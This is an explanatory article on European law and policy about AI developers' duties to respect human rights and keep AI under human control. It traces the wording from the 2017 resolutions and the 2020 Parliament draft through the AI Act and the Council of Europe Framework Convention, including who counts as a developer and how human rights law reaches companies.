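# AI developers' duties to respect human rights and keep AI under uninterrupted human control: the European debate

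## What are AI developers being asked to do, and which European bodies are asking?

Since 2017, European parliaments, advisory bodies and campaign groups have urged the people and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) to make systems that respect human rights and civil liberties and stay under human control at all times. Europe had no law specifically about AI when the debate began. It now has the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which the European Union (EU) adopted in 2024, and a treaty that the Council of Europe, a separate and larger organisation, opened for signature the same year. Both make some of what the campaigners wanted a legal duty, but not all of it.

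The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020) included a draft law that would have required developers to respect human rights and keep some AI under human control. Under Article 5, anyone developing, deploying or using any AI in the EU would have had to do so "in full respect of human dignity, autonomy and safety" and of people's other fundamental rights. Article 7 covered only "high-risk" technology, meaning technology with a significant risk of harming people in breach of fundamental rights and safety rules. Developers would have had to build it in a way that "guarantees full human oversight at any time" and lets people regain full control when they need it, by altering or halting the technology.

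An example shows why developers are asked both to respect human rights and to keep AI under uninterrupted human control. Suppose a city benefits office uses software that scores claimants for their risk of fraud, and a high score suspends the payment while the office investigates. The software searches bank records and household details, which affects claimants' privacy. If it scores people with foreign names higher for no good reason, it discriminates. A claimant who cannot find out why her money stopped has little chance of challenging the decision. Human control matters too, because if the suspension takes effect overnight and nobody reviews it for a month, a mistake can leave her unable to pay her rent.

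Either safeguard can fail even when the other works. An official might personally approve every suspension and still pass on the bias in the scores. Even a fair and reasonably accurate system will flag some honest people, who need someone with the power to reverse the decision.

The office is invented, but European officials have raised concerns about such systems. Mijatović (2019), then the commissioner, wrote in *Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights calls for human rights* that non-governmental organisations had alerted her to difficulties with automated decisions in social benefits services. EU lawmakers raised a related problem in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act. They gave the example of biased eligibility and risk-scoring tools for public permits and licences, which can in effect shut some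 groups out of public services.

### Human rights, fundamental rights and civil liberties

These three phrases overlap heavily in meaning, and people often use them interchangeably, but they involve different texts and different courts.

Human rights are the rights that international treaties protect. Europe's main human rights treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, which covers rights including life, liberty, fair trial, private life, expression and assembly. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg interprets the Convention, and people who have run out of appeals at home can bring cases there against states, but not against companies. A committee of experts interprets a related treaty, the European Social Charter, which covers work, health and social security.

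The March 2025 draft of the Council of Europe's *Handbook on human rights and artificial intelligence* (2025) noted that both treaties apply to AI, but that neither the court nor the committee had yet directly addressed AI's impact on human rights. Lawyers relying on the treaties therefore had to argue largely from cases about other matters.

The EU uses the term "fundamental rights" for the rights in its own Charter of Fundamental Rights. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes the Charter as a single text covering personal, civic, political, economic and social rights. The Charter is broader than the Convention in some areas. For example, it has a separate article on data protection, whereas the Strasbourg court has had to derive that protection from the Convention's right to private life. The Court of Justice of the EU, in Luxembourg,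 is the final interpreter of the Charter, which binds the EU's institutions, as well as member states when they implement EU law. National judges apply both the Charter and the Convention, and most disputes go no further than a national court.

Civil liberties are the rights that protect a person from interference, such as privacy, free expression, assembly and liberty. They have no European court or catalogue of their own, but nearly all of them are already in both the Convention and the Charter. In the benefits case, the claimant's objection to the office searching through her bank records is a civil liberties complaint, while her claim to the benefit itself rests on a social right. Calling on developers to respect "human rights and civil liberties" therefore adds little to calling on them to respect human rights. The extra words mostly signal that the speaker is thinking of surveillance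 and state power.

### Who can make binding law

The Council of Europe has 46 member states, including all 27 members of the EU. It is separate from the Council of the EU, which is an EU institution.

Three parts of the Council of Europe matter here. The Parliamentary Assembly consists of delegates from national parliaments, who debate and pass resolutions and recommendations but cannot legislate. The Committee of Ministers consists of the member states' foreign ministers, usually represented by their ambassadors. It can issue non-binding recommendations and adopt treaties, which bind the states that ratify them. The third is the European Court of Human Rights, and a state that loses a case there must comply with the judgment.

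All of these measures are addressed to states and don't directly bind developers. In its 2020 recommendation on algorithmic systems, which the Armenian group Helsinki Citizens' Assembly-Vanadzor republished, the Committee of Ministers asked governments to review their laws and their own practices in buying, designing, developing and deploying such systems.

A draft Council of Europe recommendation for the Committee spreads responsibility over every stage of the work, from collecting data through designing the model to putting it into use. It also states that risk management should include the option of refusing to deploy a system whose possible harms are too grave. But a government would have to turn any of this into national law before a company had to obey it.

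On 17 May 2019, the member states' foreign ministers agreed to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible, as reported by Ó Fathaigh of the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law. This led five years later to the Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, a treaty that also places its obligations on states.

Unlike the Council of Europe, the EU can pass regulations, which bind companies in every member state without national parliaments having to re-enact them. Under the ordinary procedure, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a text. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, then negotiate over the text and must both adopt it. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, trade unions and other civil society groups, also gives an opinion,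 which lawmakers may ignore. The preamble to the EU's Digital Omnibus, for example, records a Commission proposal, opinions from the Economic and Social Committee and two other bodies, and adoption by Parliament and Council on 8 July 2026.

The European Parliament cannot start a law by itself, so the resolution containing its 2020 draft did not bind developers. Parliament adopted the resolution on 20 October 2020 by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020). Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, Parliament could only request a proposal from the Commission, which could decline if it gave reasons. In April 2021 the Commission proposed its own text, which became the AI Act after three years of negotiation.

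Many of the European bodies that called for human control "at all times", mostly between 2017 and 2020, could not impose it.

### Developers, providers and deployers

The change of text also changed who would have the duties. Article 4(g) of the European Parliament's draft defines a developer as any person or organisation that takes "decisions that determine and control the course or manner of the development" of AI. This is close to the everyday meaning of the word, since the developer is whoever made the design choices.

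The AI Act's 68 definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, do not include "developer". *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) counts six main categories of actor in the article, and the most important for anyone who builds AI is the "provider". A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and then releases it under its own name or brand, either by placing it on the market or, in the case of a system, by putting it into service. It makes no difference whether anyone pays for it. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

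The provider is the person or organisation that releases the system under its own name. Often the provider also designed it. If a software firm designs a fraud-scoring tool and sells it to a benefits office under its own brand, the firm is both developer and provider, and the office is the deployer.

If the office instead hires a contractor to build the tool and runs it under the office's own name, the office is both provider and deployer, because the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use. The contractor can make nearly every technical decision, and so be a developer in Parliament's sense, without being the provider of that system. A laboratory that trains an experimental model and never releases or uses it would also have been a developer under the 2020 draft, but it is not a provider under the Act, whose definition of a general-purpose model excludes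 models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

Large language models complicate this, because one company usually trains the model and others build products on it. If the fraud tool runs on such a model, the company that markets the model is the model's provider, and the firm that builds the tool is a "downstream provider" responsible for its own system.

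The role of provider can also pass to another organisation, for example one that substantially modifies a high-risk system. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that specific system. It must still share documentation, known limitations and technical access with the new provider, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The amendments did not change the definitions of provider and deployer.

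The 2020 draft and the AI Act define "deployer" differently. In the 2020 draft, deployment included placing a system on the market, so a company selling AI could be a deployer, while people who only used the system were "users". The AI Act dropped the "user" category and calls the organisation using the system the "deployer". A reference to deployers from 2020 may therefore mean the vendor rather than the customer.

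On balance, the Act's approach is easier to enforce, because an inspector can read a trademark more easily than reconstruct who decided what during development. But some people with real influence over a system's behaviour fall outside the main category, and the Act can reach them only through their contracts with the provider, if at all.

### In the loop, on the loop and in command

European discussions of human control rely on three phrases that became standard in 2019. On 8 April that year, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent group set up by the European Commission, presented its ethics guidelines, having received more than 500 comments on an earlier draft. The Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page summarises them. The first of the seven requirements is "human agency and oversight", and the three phrases are the group's names for ways to achieve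 it. The Commission defined all three in a policy paper of the same date, and said that the guidelines were non-binding and created no new legal obligations.

- **Human in the loop** means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. In the benefits office, a caseworker would examine each flag before any payment stopped. The Commission's definition comes with a warning that this "in many cases is neither possible nor desirable".
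- **Human on the loop** means that people can intervene while the system is being designed, and monitor it once it is running. In common use the phrase has come to stress the running system: the software suspends payments by itself while a supervisor watches and can step in. The Commission's mention of design matters for developers, because that is the stage they control.
- **Human in command** means that people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it. The city might decide not to score claimants at all. It might also leave certain cases to the staff's discretion, or make sure that staff can override a score.

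These three approaches can be combined. Managers who are in command of a system may decide to put a caseworker in the loop for suspensions and leave routine reminders to the software. The Commission accepted lighter supervision for a system that might recommend an unsuitable book than for one that might misdiagnose a cancer. It also held that, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance the system needs. On that view, a developer can partly make up for less human control with other safeguards. The phrase "at any time" in the 2020 draft leaves much less room for this substitution, at least for high-risk technology.

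Article 3 of the AI Act does not define any of the three phrases. It also does not define "human oversight", the term the Act uses, but a separate article describes what human oversight involves.

"Uninterrupted human control" has even less legal standing. It is not a defined legal term and does not seem to occur in European legislation or treaties. The nearest wording in the European Parliament's draft is "full human oversight at any time" in Article 7, and the draft's definitions do not explain what that would have required.

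## How have European institutions argued for human control "at all times"?

In 2017, three European bodies called for lasting human control of AI: the European Parliament in a February resolution on robots, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe in April, and the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) in an opinion at the end of May. Their wording was similar, but they gave different reasons, which affect what kind of control a developer would have to build.

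### Three calls in 2017

Parliament's resolution of 16 February, on civil law rules for robotics, called it essential for humans to have control over intelligent machines at all times. It did not argue the point at length, though its preamble raised the possibility of AI one day surpassing human intellectual capacity. The resolution dealt mainly with liability. Self-driving cars were coming, and it was unclear who would pay for injuries they caused. Parliament asked the Commission to consider creating a legal status for robots in the long run, to settle who would be liable for the damage they caused.

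Parliament attached a voluntary code of conduct for robotics engineers and a voluntary "licence" for designers to the resolution. In the code, it called on engineers to respect people's fundamental rights, dignity, privacy and safety. It also treated reversibility as a condition of control, so engineers should program robots so that users can undo an action or a series of actions. In the licence, it called for obvious opt-out mechanisms, meaning kill switches, as far as these were consistent with reasonable design objectives.

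*Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, 2017), better known as Recommendation 2102, responds in part to the European Parliament's idea of a legal status for robots. Boriss Cilevičs, a Latvian member of the Assembly, reviewed the draft in an opinion published under the same title (Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, 2017). He admitted that lawyers had very little expertise in the subject and that some of it might sound like science fiction. He thought AI was distinctive because it can produce results its programmer did not directly envisage, but he argued that accountability lies with a human being whatever the circumstances.

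The Assembly adopted his amendment almost word for word as paragraph 9.1.1. Under this paragraph, nobody can escape accountability for a human rights violation by pointing to the AI's "independent" decision. It names the "creators, owners and managers" of AI systems and applies even where no human operator ordered the harmful act. In the benefits office example, the firm that built the fraud-scoring tool could not excuse itself by saying that the software had taught itself to give people with foreign names higher risk scores.

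Paragraph 9.1.5 covers design as well as use. It states that algorithms, and software meant to persuade people, must fully respect the dignity and human rights of all users, especially vulnerable ones such as elderly people and people with disabilities. The word "users" is a weak point because it may not cover people the software is used on, such as a benefits claimant whom an office scores with it.

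Under paragraph 9.3, every machine, robot or AI "artefact" must remain under human control, and where its intelligence comes solely from software, people must be able to withdraw any power they have given it. In the example, the city could let software suspend payments only if it could withdraw that power entirely, not just reverse a single suspension. In practice, the city would also need enough trained staff to do the work by hand. The paragraph does not specify how closely anyone must watch the software while it has that power.

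The Assembly reasoned in the opening paragraphs that lawmakers were finding it hard to keep up with technology, so protecting human dignity would take new forms of governance and public debate. It also cited the Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on biomedicine, under which the interests and welfare of the human being prevail over the sole interest of society or science.

The recommendation created no duties, because the Assembly only proposed guidelines on these issues in paragraph 9. In October the Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe (2017) gave a lukewarm reply in a document with the same title. The ministers' deputies agreed with the "general thrust" of the recommendation. They answered paragraph 9 mostly by pointing to data protection work, including the planned modernisation of the Council of Europe's data protection convention, and did not mention paragraph 9.3.

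The data protection committee's comments, attached to the reply, came closer. They described a planned right to have one's views considered in any significant decision based solely on automated processing. This right would give the benefits claimant a say in the decision, but it would not give anyone the power to switch the software off.

Catelijne Muller, a Dutch member of the EESC's Workers' Group, gave the demand its best-known form. In a press release on the EESC opinion *Artificial Intelligence*, for which she was rapporteur, she called for a "human-in-command approach" in which "people retain control over these machines at all times". Beyond technical control, she also wanted people to decide "if, when and how" to use AI, including whether they want it to do certain jobs, provide care or make medical decisions, and whether they will accept AI that may put their safety, privacy or autonomy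 at risk.

The EESC added that business could not settle these matters alone, and Muller called for European standards for AI like those for food and household appliances. The EESC also opposed legal status for robots, arguing that makers would have less reason to prevent harm if they were no longer liable for it. Muller later joined the Commission's expert group, which included "human in command" in its 2019 guidelines.

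### How "at any time" became "when needed"

By 2020 Parliament was drafting a law. In January its internal market committee backed a draft resolution saying that automated decision-making should always require human oversight, according to EUobserver's *AI must have human oversight, MEPs recommend*. In May Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish socialist and the rapporteur in charge of the text, presented a broader draft to the Legal Affairs Committee. *European Parliament*, a short web page by the civil liberties group Statewatch, reproduced the draft's first paragraph, which said that developing, deploying and using AI of any kind should always "allow the retrieval of human control at any time".

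Parltrack, a website that compiles Parliament's records, lists 1,489 amendments by members to the file. According to its page *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2020/2012(INL)*, Voss, a German Christian Democrat, proposed in amendment 72 to insert "high-risk" before "artificial intelligence" in García del Blanco's paragraph and replace "at any time" with "when needed". He gave his reasoning in another amendment, arguing that the rules should be proportionate, avoid unnecessary burdens, especially for small firms, and cover only technologies that pose a significant risk.

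Andrzej Halicki, a Polish member of the same political group, signed several of Voss's other amendments, according to Parltrack's *143 Amendments of Andrzej HALICKI*. Adrián Vázquez Lázara, a Spanish liberal, proposed only half of the change. His amendment 73, listed in Parltrack's *134 Amendments of Adrián VÁZQUEZ LÁZARA*, limited the paragraph to high-risk AI but kept "at any time".

Support for strong human control also came from the right. Beata Kempa, a Polish conservative, proposed in the civil liberties committee that people should always supervise AI when using it, as Parltrack's *4 Amendments of Beata KEMPA* records. She also wrote that technology should serve humans and "not replace or decide for them", and Parliament's final resolution uses nearly the same phrase.

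The versions compare as follows.

| Text | AI covered | What people must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| García del Blanco's draft, paragraph 1 | All | Retrieve control at any time |
| Vázquez Lázara's amendment 73 | High-risk | Retrieve control at any time |
| Voss's amendment 72 | High-risk | Retrieve control when needed |
| Final resolution, paragraph 11 | High-risk | Retrieve control when needed |
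| Annexed draft law, Article 7(1) | High-risk | Exercise full oversight at any time |
| Annexed draft law, Article 7(2) | High-risk | Regain full control when needed |

Voss's wording went into paragraph 11, but "at any time" remained in Article 7(1) of the annexed draft law. The full Parliament kept both wordings when it voted on 20 October. The official Romanian version of the adopted text (European Parliament, 2020) uses "atunci când este necesar" (when necessary) in paragraph 11 and "în permanență" (permanently) in Article 7(1). Silicon Republic, a technology news site, reported that high-risk AI would have to allow human oversight at any time.

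The Romanian wording is a little stronger than the English. "At any time" may mean someone can check the system whenever they like, whereas permanent oversight suggests someone is always watching.

The two parts of Article 7 are compatible if oversight differs from control, so that someone supervises the whole time and takes over when there is a reason to. The verbs "retrieve" and "regain" support this reading, because a person can only regain control that she does not have at that moment. Even the May draft, the most demanding version of the paragraph, therefore allowed a system to run by itself some of the time.

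The phrase "when needed" may have conceded little in practice, since designers can rarely predict when somebody will need to take over and would usually have to provide the means at all times anyway. The difference would matter more in a dispute. A caseworker with control "at any time" could override a fraud score without giving a reason, whereas "when needed" would let the vendor build a tool that accepts overrides only in certain situations and argue that there was no need in the others. Paragraph 11 leaves open who decides when there is a need. The restriction to high-risk AI was probably the larger concession, since it removed the demand for every system below that threshold.

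Voss tried but failed to add the same restriction to recital 10 of the draft law, one of the introductory clauses that explain a law without creating duties of their own. In that recital, the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee wrote that decisions made or informed by AI should remain subject to "meaningful human review, judgment, intervention and control", with no mention of high risk. It added that technical complexity should never stop the deployer or user from at least shutting a system down, altering or halting it, or returning it to an earlier safe state when it might break the rules.

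In a statement from the S&D Group, Parliament's socialists and democrats, García del Blanco defended the plan as a chance to set binding standards while there was still a "window of opportunity". The resolution contained both "at any time" and "when needed", so members who disagreed about how much human control they wanted could all vote for it. Its large majority therefore does not necessarily show a broad consensus on human control. The European Parliament's summary of the resolution simply listed "human-controlled" technology among the principles.

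### From every machine to particular uses

Parliament's later resolutions asked for human control in more specific settings. In January 2021 it demanded that people be able to correct or disable AI that behaves in unforeseen ways, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Guidelines for military and non-military use of Artificial Intelligence*. The vote was much closer, at 364 to 274 with 52 abstentions, but the resolution also covered autonomous weapons and social scoring, so the result does not reliably show how members felt about human control in general.

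In October 2021, the European Parliament turned to policing. According to PSCE's *Parliament votes against the use of AI for biometric surveillance*, members wanted human operators to "always make the final decisions", which amounts to keeping a human in the loop. On 25 November 2025, the European Parliament (2025) voted by 426 to 182, with 39 abstentions, for a resolution on AI in finance that called for human oversight of fully autonomous systems. This call is consistent with the distinction in Article 7 of the 2020 draft, because people can supervise a system that runs by itself.

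Some members of the European Parliament still wanted a general principle of human oversight. In an opinion on the proposed AI Act, the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee (2022) added a recital listing human agency and oversight among the principles AI systems should respect. The adopted Act's article on human oversight covers only high-risk systems.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe changed its position more sharply. On 22 October 2020, two days after Parliament's vote, the Assembly's Standing Committee adopted *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2020). The Assembly now considered companies' voluntary ethical principles inadequate and wanted a legally binding instrument. The Council of Europe produced one in 2024, the Framework Convention.

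The Assembly's list of principles for that instrument included "human responsibility for decisions", liability and remedies, but not the 2017 demand that people be able to withdraw a machine's power. The Assembly was now more worried about who controls AI companies. It argued that a few large firms held so much data and influence that they might threaten the democratic order, and that they should be under democratic oversight.

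The EESC continued to call for human control in all cases, but its members were divided. In January 2025 it voted 142 to 103, with 14 abstentions, to adopt Franca Salis-Madinier's opinion on "pro-worker AI". According to the EESC's account of the debate, the opinion called for rules to close gaps in the protection of workers' rights and to ensure that humans stay in control in all human-machine interactions. It also gave worker involvement a central role.

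The Employers' Group opposed the 2025 opinion and attached a counter-opinion, which argued that the EU already had the tools to embrace AI and that existing law would ensure its smooth deployment. The group was objecting to more rules rather than to human control, and its objection has some merit. EU data protection law already restricted decisions based solely on automated processing, and the AI Act was already law. The phrase "all human-machine interactions" is also very broad, and would seem to include a worker using a spelling checker.

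But the employers were partly relying on the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include many systems used to hire and manage staff. Those duties did not yet apply in January 2025, and the Digital Omnibus then postponed them. Workers could reasonably answer that the duties could not fill a gap in protection until they took effect.

### What each argument supports

The institutions relied on dignity, accountability, democratic choice and safety. Speakers often ran these arguments together, although they call for different things from developers.

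Both the Assembly and Parliament have appealed to human dignity. The Assembly argued that the human being comes before the interests of society or science, and Parliament argued that technology should serve people and not decide for them. The rapporteurs for Parliament's approval of the Framework Convention also appealed to dignity, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

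The argument is strongest where a decision seriously affects one person. In its 2020 report, the European Parliament's committee held that AI should never replace humans in issuing court judgments, and that decisions by public authorities needed meaningful human intervention. In an opinion for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, Cilevičs raised the possibility that replacing all human contact in care with robots would breach Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which prohibits inhuman or degrading treatment. The Assembly wanted people in care to be able to choose contact with a human instead of a robot.

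These are all demands for a person to be present at particular moments. They justify having a caseworker read a claimant's file before her payment stops, but they have little to do with software that schedules a factory's deliveries. The appeal to the Oviedo Convention is also incomplete, because the Convention's principle concerns whose interests prevail, and an unsupervised system might serve a patient's interests very well. A defence of human control based on dignity also needs the claim that being judged or cared for by a person has value in itself. Many people believe that, but the 2017 and 2020 texts mostly assume it without arguing for it.

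The argument from accountability provides less support for permanent control than its prominence suggests. Paragraph 9.1.1 holds creators, owners and managers accountable even when nobody ordered the harmful act, so their accountability cannot depend on their having controlled the system at the time. A claimant needs a way to find out who built and ran the software, and a court that can order them to put things right.

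Accountability can still lead to control indirectly, because a developer who must answer for whatever a system does has a good reason to build in a way of stopping it. Parliament linked the two more directly for weapons. The 2020 report placed the whole responsibility for military AI on human operators, on the grounds that there must be meaningful human monitoring and control. It seems unfair to blame an operator for something she could not have prevented, so this kind of responsibility does require control. Unlike the Assembly's version, it also makes it easier for the developer to blame the operator when something goes wrong, because she is formally in control.

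Muller's point about "if, when and how" supports control "at all times" by the public and its representatives. They may decide not to use AI for some task, and they should be able to change their minds later. That requires laws, public debate and, at work, negotiation with employees. A developer's kill switch would not be enough, because engineers at a single company could control a system that a whole country depends on while the public had no say. The Assembly's 2020 concern about powerful companies follows from the same argument.

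For developers, this means not making customers so dependent on a system that they cannot stop using it. A city that has dismissed all its fraud investigators is legally free to stop using the software, but may be unable to in practice. None of the three 2017 texts sets out what developers should do about this, although the Assembly's demand that power be withdrawable comes close.

**Safety.** Of the four, this argument best supports a technical duty on developers. If a system may behave in ways its makers did not foresee, somebody should always be able to stop it, because nobody knows when it will do so. The kill switches of 2017 and the shutdown recital of 2020 both follow from this reasoning. It requires people to be able to intervene, but not to keep intervening.

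Safety can also be a reason to limit human control. The 2020 report noted that human error plays a part in about 95% of road accidents in the EU, and that AI could reduce deaths through better reaction times. The figure shows that leaving a person in charge does not guarantee safety, though it is not evidence that AI drivers make fewer mistakes. In defence, the committee accepted that information might arrive too fast for human analysts early in a crisis, and that AI could help them keep up.

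Stopping a system can itself be dangerous. The committee raised the case of patients with advanced medical appliances whose maker no longer supports them, and wanted independent authorities to be able to maintain and repair the devices. Switching off such a device could be the worst outcome for the patient. Recital 10 allows for this by including a return to an earlier safe state among the options. A developer who took the safety argument seriously would therefore have to work out what state each system should be in after a person takes over.

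## Can human rights law bind a private AI developer?

The European Convention on Human Rights binds only states. A claimant who loses her benefits because of a biased fraud score therefore cannot take the company that built the software to the European Court of Human Rights. Companies build most AI, so holding developers to human rights standards requires some other law.

Human rights law can still apply to companies indirectly. States have to protect people from companies as well as from officials, EU judges apply a few Charter rights in disputes between private parties, and parliaments can turn a right into an ordinary legal duty. The United Nations also has a non-binding standard for companies.

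### When the state answers for a company's conduct

The Strasbourg court has long held that a state can break the Convention by failing to act. A state must respect rights itself and also has *positive obligations*, duties to protect people's rights against others, including companies. The December 2008 judgment in *K.U. v. Finland* is a useful example because the case centred on what an internet company had refused to do.

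In 1999 somebody posted a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy, with a link to a page showing his photograph. A man answered it. The police asked the internet provider to identify the person who had posted it, but the provider refused because Finnish law required it to keep such information confidential. The Finnish courts held that they had no power to order disclosure for this type of offence.

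The boy took Finland to the European Court of Human Rights and won. The judges reasoned that the right to private life in Article 8 requires practical and effective protection, and that a criminal offence deters few people if the police cannot identify the offender. They said Finland's lawmakers should have found a way to reconcile customers' confidentiality with the protection of children, and that by 1999 they had had enough warning that criminals could use the internet. Finland had changed its law by the time of the judgment. The provider, which had only followed the old law, was not a party to the case.

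A benefits claimant could make a similar argument against a state that lets vendors sell scoring software without testing it for bias, but she would need to prove more than harm. The legal scholar Stoyanova (2025) explains in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that a breach also depends on what the state knew about the risk, on causation and on reasonableness. A state that foresaw a harm and could have prevented it may still not be in breach if the necessary measure would have damaged other legitimate interests. The claimant first has to show that the software contributed to her loss, and she may not know that the benefits office used any.

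Even a successful case would be slow to affect the developer. The boy in the Finnish case waited nine years, and a government that loses in Strasbourg usually has some choice about how to change its law.

### Charter rights and national law

The EU's Charter is also addressed to public bodies, but the EU's Court of Justice has let people use parts of it against private ones. Vera Egenberger, who belonged to no church, applied for a job with a German Protestant organisation that required church membership, and did not get an interview. In *Egenberger* (2018), the court held that the Charter's ban on religious discrimination is enough by itself to give people a right against a private party in a field that EU law covers. National judges must set aside any national law that conflicts with that right.

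Four years earlier, in *Association de médiation sociale*, the same court had refused to give this effect to workers' right to information and consultation. The Charter article on that right leaves its content to other legislation, so the judges thought it too incomplete to apply by itself. A right is therefore more likely to bind a company directly if its content is definite.

A job applicant could therefore rely on the Charter against an employer whose hiring tool rejected her because of her religion. Her case against the company that developed the tool is weaker because she never applied to that company. The Charter is more likely to affect developers through the interpretation of EU legislation that already binds companies, which is possible only where such legislation exists. In *Google Spain* (2014), for example, the court read data protection law in the light of the Charter and held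 that a search engine may have to remove links from the results of a search for a person's name.

Most of the duties that bind companies day to day come from national laws on discrimination, data protection and consumer protection. These laws apply to companies directly, and ordinary courts can enforce them. Some countries also extend human rights duties to private bodies that perform public functions, as the UK does in its Human Rights Act 1998. Such a law might cover a firm that runs benefit checks for a city, but probably not one that only sells the city a scoring tool.

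### The responsibility to respect

In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Harvard political scientist John Ruggie had drafted. Under the principles, states have a "duty" to protect human rights and companies have a "responsibility" to respect them. Ruggie chose these words deliberately, because the responsibility is a standard of expected conduct, not a legal obligation. It applies to companies of every size, even where national law requires less.

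The responsibility covers harm that a company causes or contributes to, and harm directly linked to its products through a business relationship. The second kind matters a great deal for AI. If a city uses a fraud-scoring tool in a discriminatory way that its developer never intended, the developer should still try to address the harm.

A company should begin with a public policy commitment and then carry out *human rights due diligence*, which has four steps:

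1. **Assess the impacts.** The developer of the fraud tool would work out whose rights the tool might harm and how, with the help of experts and of claimants or their representatives. It should start before release and repeat the exercise when the tool or its use changes.
2. **Act on the findings.** It might drop a data source that stands in for ethnicity, or refuse to offer automatic suspension of payments. Where a customer causes the harm, the developer should use whatever leverage it has, such as contract terms, and consider ending the relationship if that fails.
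3. **Track the results.** After release, it would check error rates for different groups and ask claimants' organisations what has happened to people.
4. **Report.** It would publish enough for outsiders to judge whether its response was adequate.

If the company finds that it has caused or contributed to harm, it should also help put things right. If it cannot address every harm at once, it should start with the most severe, judged by how grave they are, how many people they affect and how hard they are to reverse. In due diligence, a family's eviction therefore takes priority over a lawsuit, though ordinary corporate risk management might rank the lawsuit higher.

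The steps are sensible, but a company that skips them may face only criticism. Some lawmakers have tried to change that. A 2017 French law required companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, to publish and carry out a plan for preventing serious human rights abuses. The EU adopted a broader directive for large companies in 2024 and then postponed it. Size thresholds like these suit manufacturers with long supply chains better than AI developers, because a laboratory with a few hundred staff can release a model that millions of people use.

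Otherwise, human rights bodies rely on companies to cooperate voluntarily. For example, the Council of Europe (2026) signed an agreement with Microsoft to promote human rights in the age of AI, but it cannot make a less willing developer do the same.

### What the Framework Convention asks of states

The Framework Convention of 2024 was an opportunity to write duties for developers into a treaty, but like the older human rights treaties, it binds only the states that join it. Its seven principles are human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. States must also provide remedies and manage the risks of AI throughout a system's lifecycle.

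Article 3 treats companies differently depending on whom they work for. If a city hires a firm to run its fraud checks, the firm acts on the city's behalf, so the treaty applies in full and the state is answerable for what the firm does. For other private activity, such as a bank's use of a credit-scoring tool, a state need only "address" the risks and impacts, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures".

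The governments that have declared a choice have chosen differently, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine chose other appropriate measures. The EU will apply the principles and obligations through the AI Act and perhaps other EU laws, so ratification adds little to what a developer selling in the EU must already do.

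The second option looks like a loophole because the treaty's official commentary accepts voluntary measures as one way to comply. Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart in practice, since both leave states wide discretion. She also argues that the treaty imposes positive obligations to regulate companies, much as the European Convention does. On her reading, a government could choose its methods but could not leave developers unregulated.

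The treaty also has three exemptions:

- **National security.** States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international human rights law.
- **Defence.** Matters of national defence are outside the treaty altogether.
- **Research and development.** The treaty does not cover work on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

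The research exemption matters most to an ordinary developer. A firm could train and test its fraud tool on invented records without coming under the treaty. It would lose the exemption if it tried the tool on real claimants' payments. This limit is reasonable, but many of the choices that later cause discrimination, such as what the software should predict and from which data, are made before any such test.

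In November 2024 the Council of Europe's committee on AI adopted a method for the risk assessments, known as HUDERIA, short for human rights, democracy and the rule of law risk and impact assessment. Assessors first analyse the system's context, including its purpose, design and intended setting, to decide whether it needs closer study. They then consult the people it may affect. Next they estimate how grave each possible harm is, how many people it would reach, whether it is reversible and how likely it is. Finally they plan how to avoid or reduce the harms, and they repeat the process as the system changes.

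HUDERIA resembles due diligence under the UN principles, but also covers democracy and the rule of law. It is more specific than the treaty and would give a developer a usable procedure. But it is guidance, and states can meet their treaty obligations with some other method.

### How the negotiators weakened the text

Early drafts would have gone further. Stoyanova compared the Council of Europe's published drafts and found that the June 2022 and February 2023 versions referred to an "AI provider" and an "AI user", and directly covered private as well as public activity. They also gave each "AI subject", meaning a person whom a system affects, specific rights to see relevant records, to have a human review a decision and to know when they were dealing with AI. The July 2023 draft dropped all of these provisions, and the negotiators never restored them.

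The final treaty also dropped the first draft's rule for public bodies, which required a legal basis for using AI and a careful assessment beforehand of whether the use was necessary and proportionate. A benefits office would have had to justify scoring its claimants before it bought the tool. Another provision of that draft would have let national authorities ban AI systems. The final treaty only obliges states to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban".

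Stoyanova could not establish who wanted these changes, because the negotiations were confidential. Critics have blamed the United States and other countries outside the Council of Europe. The Council had also chosen a framework treaty partly because it expected more governments to join if the terms were looser.

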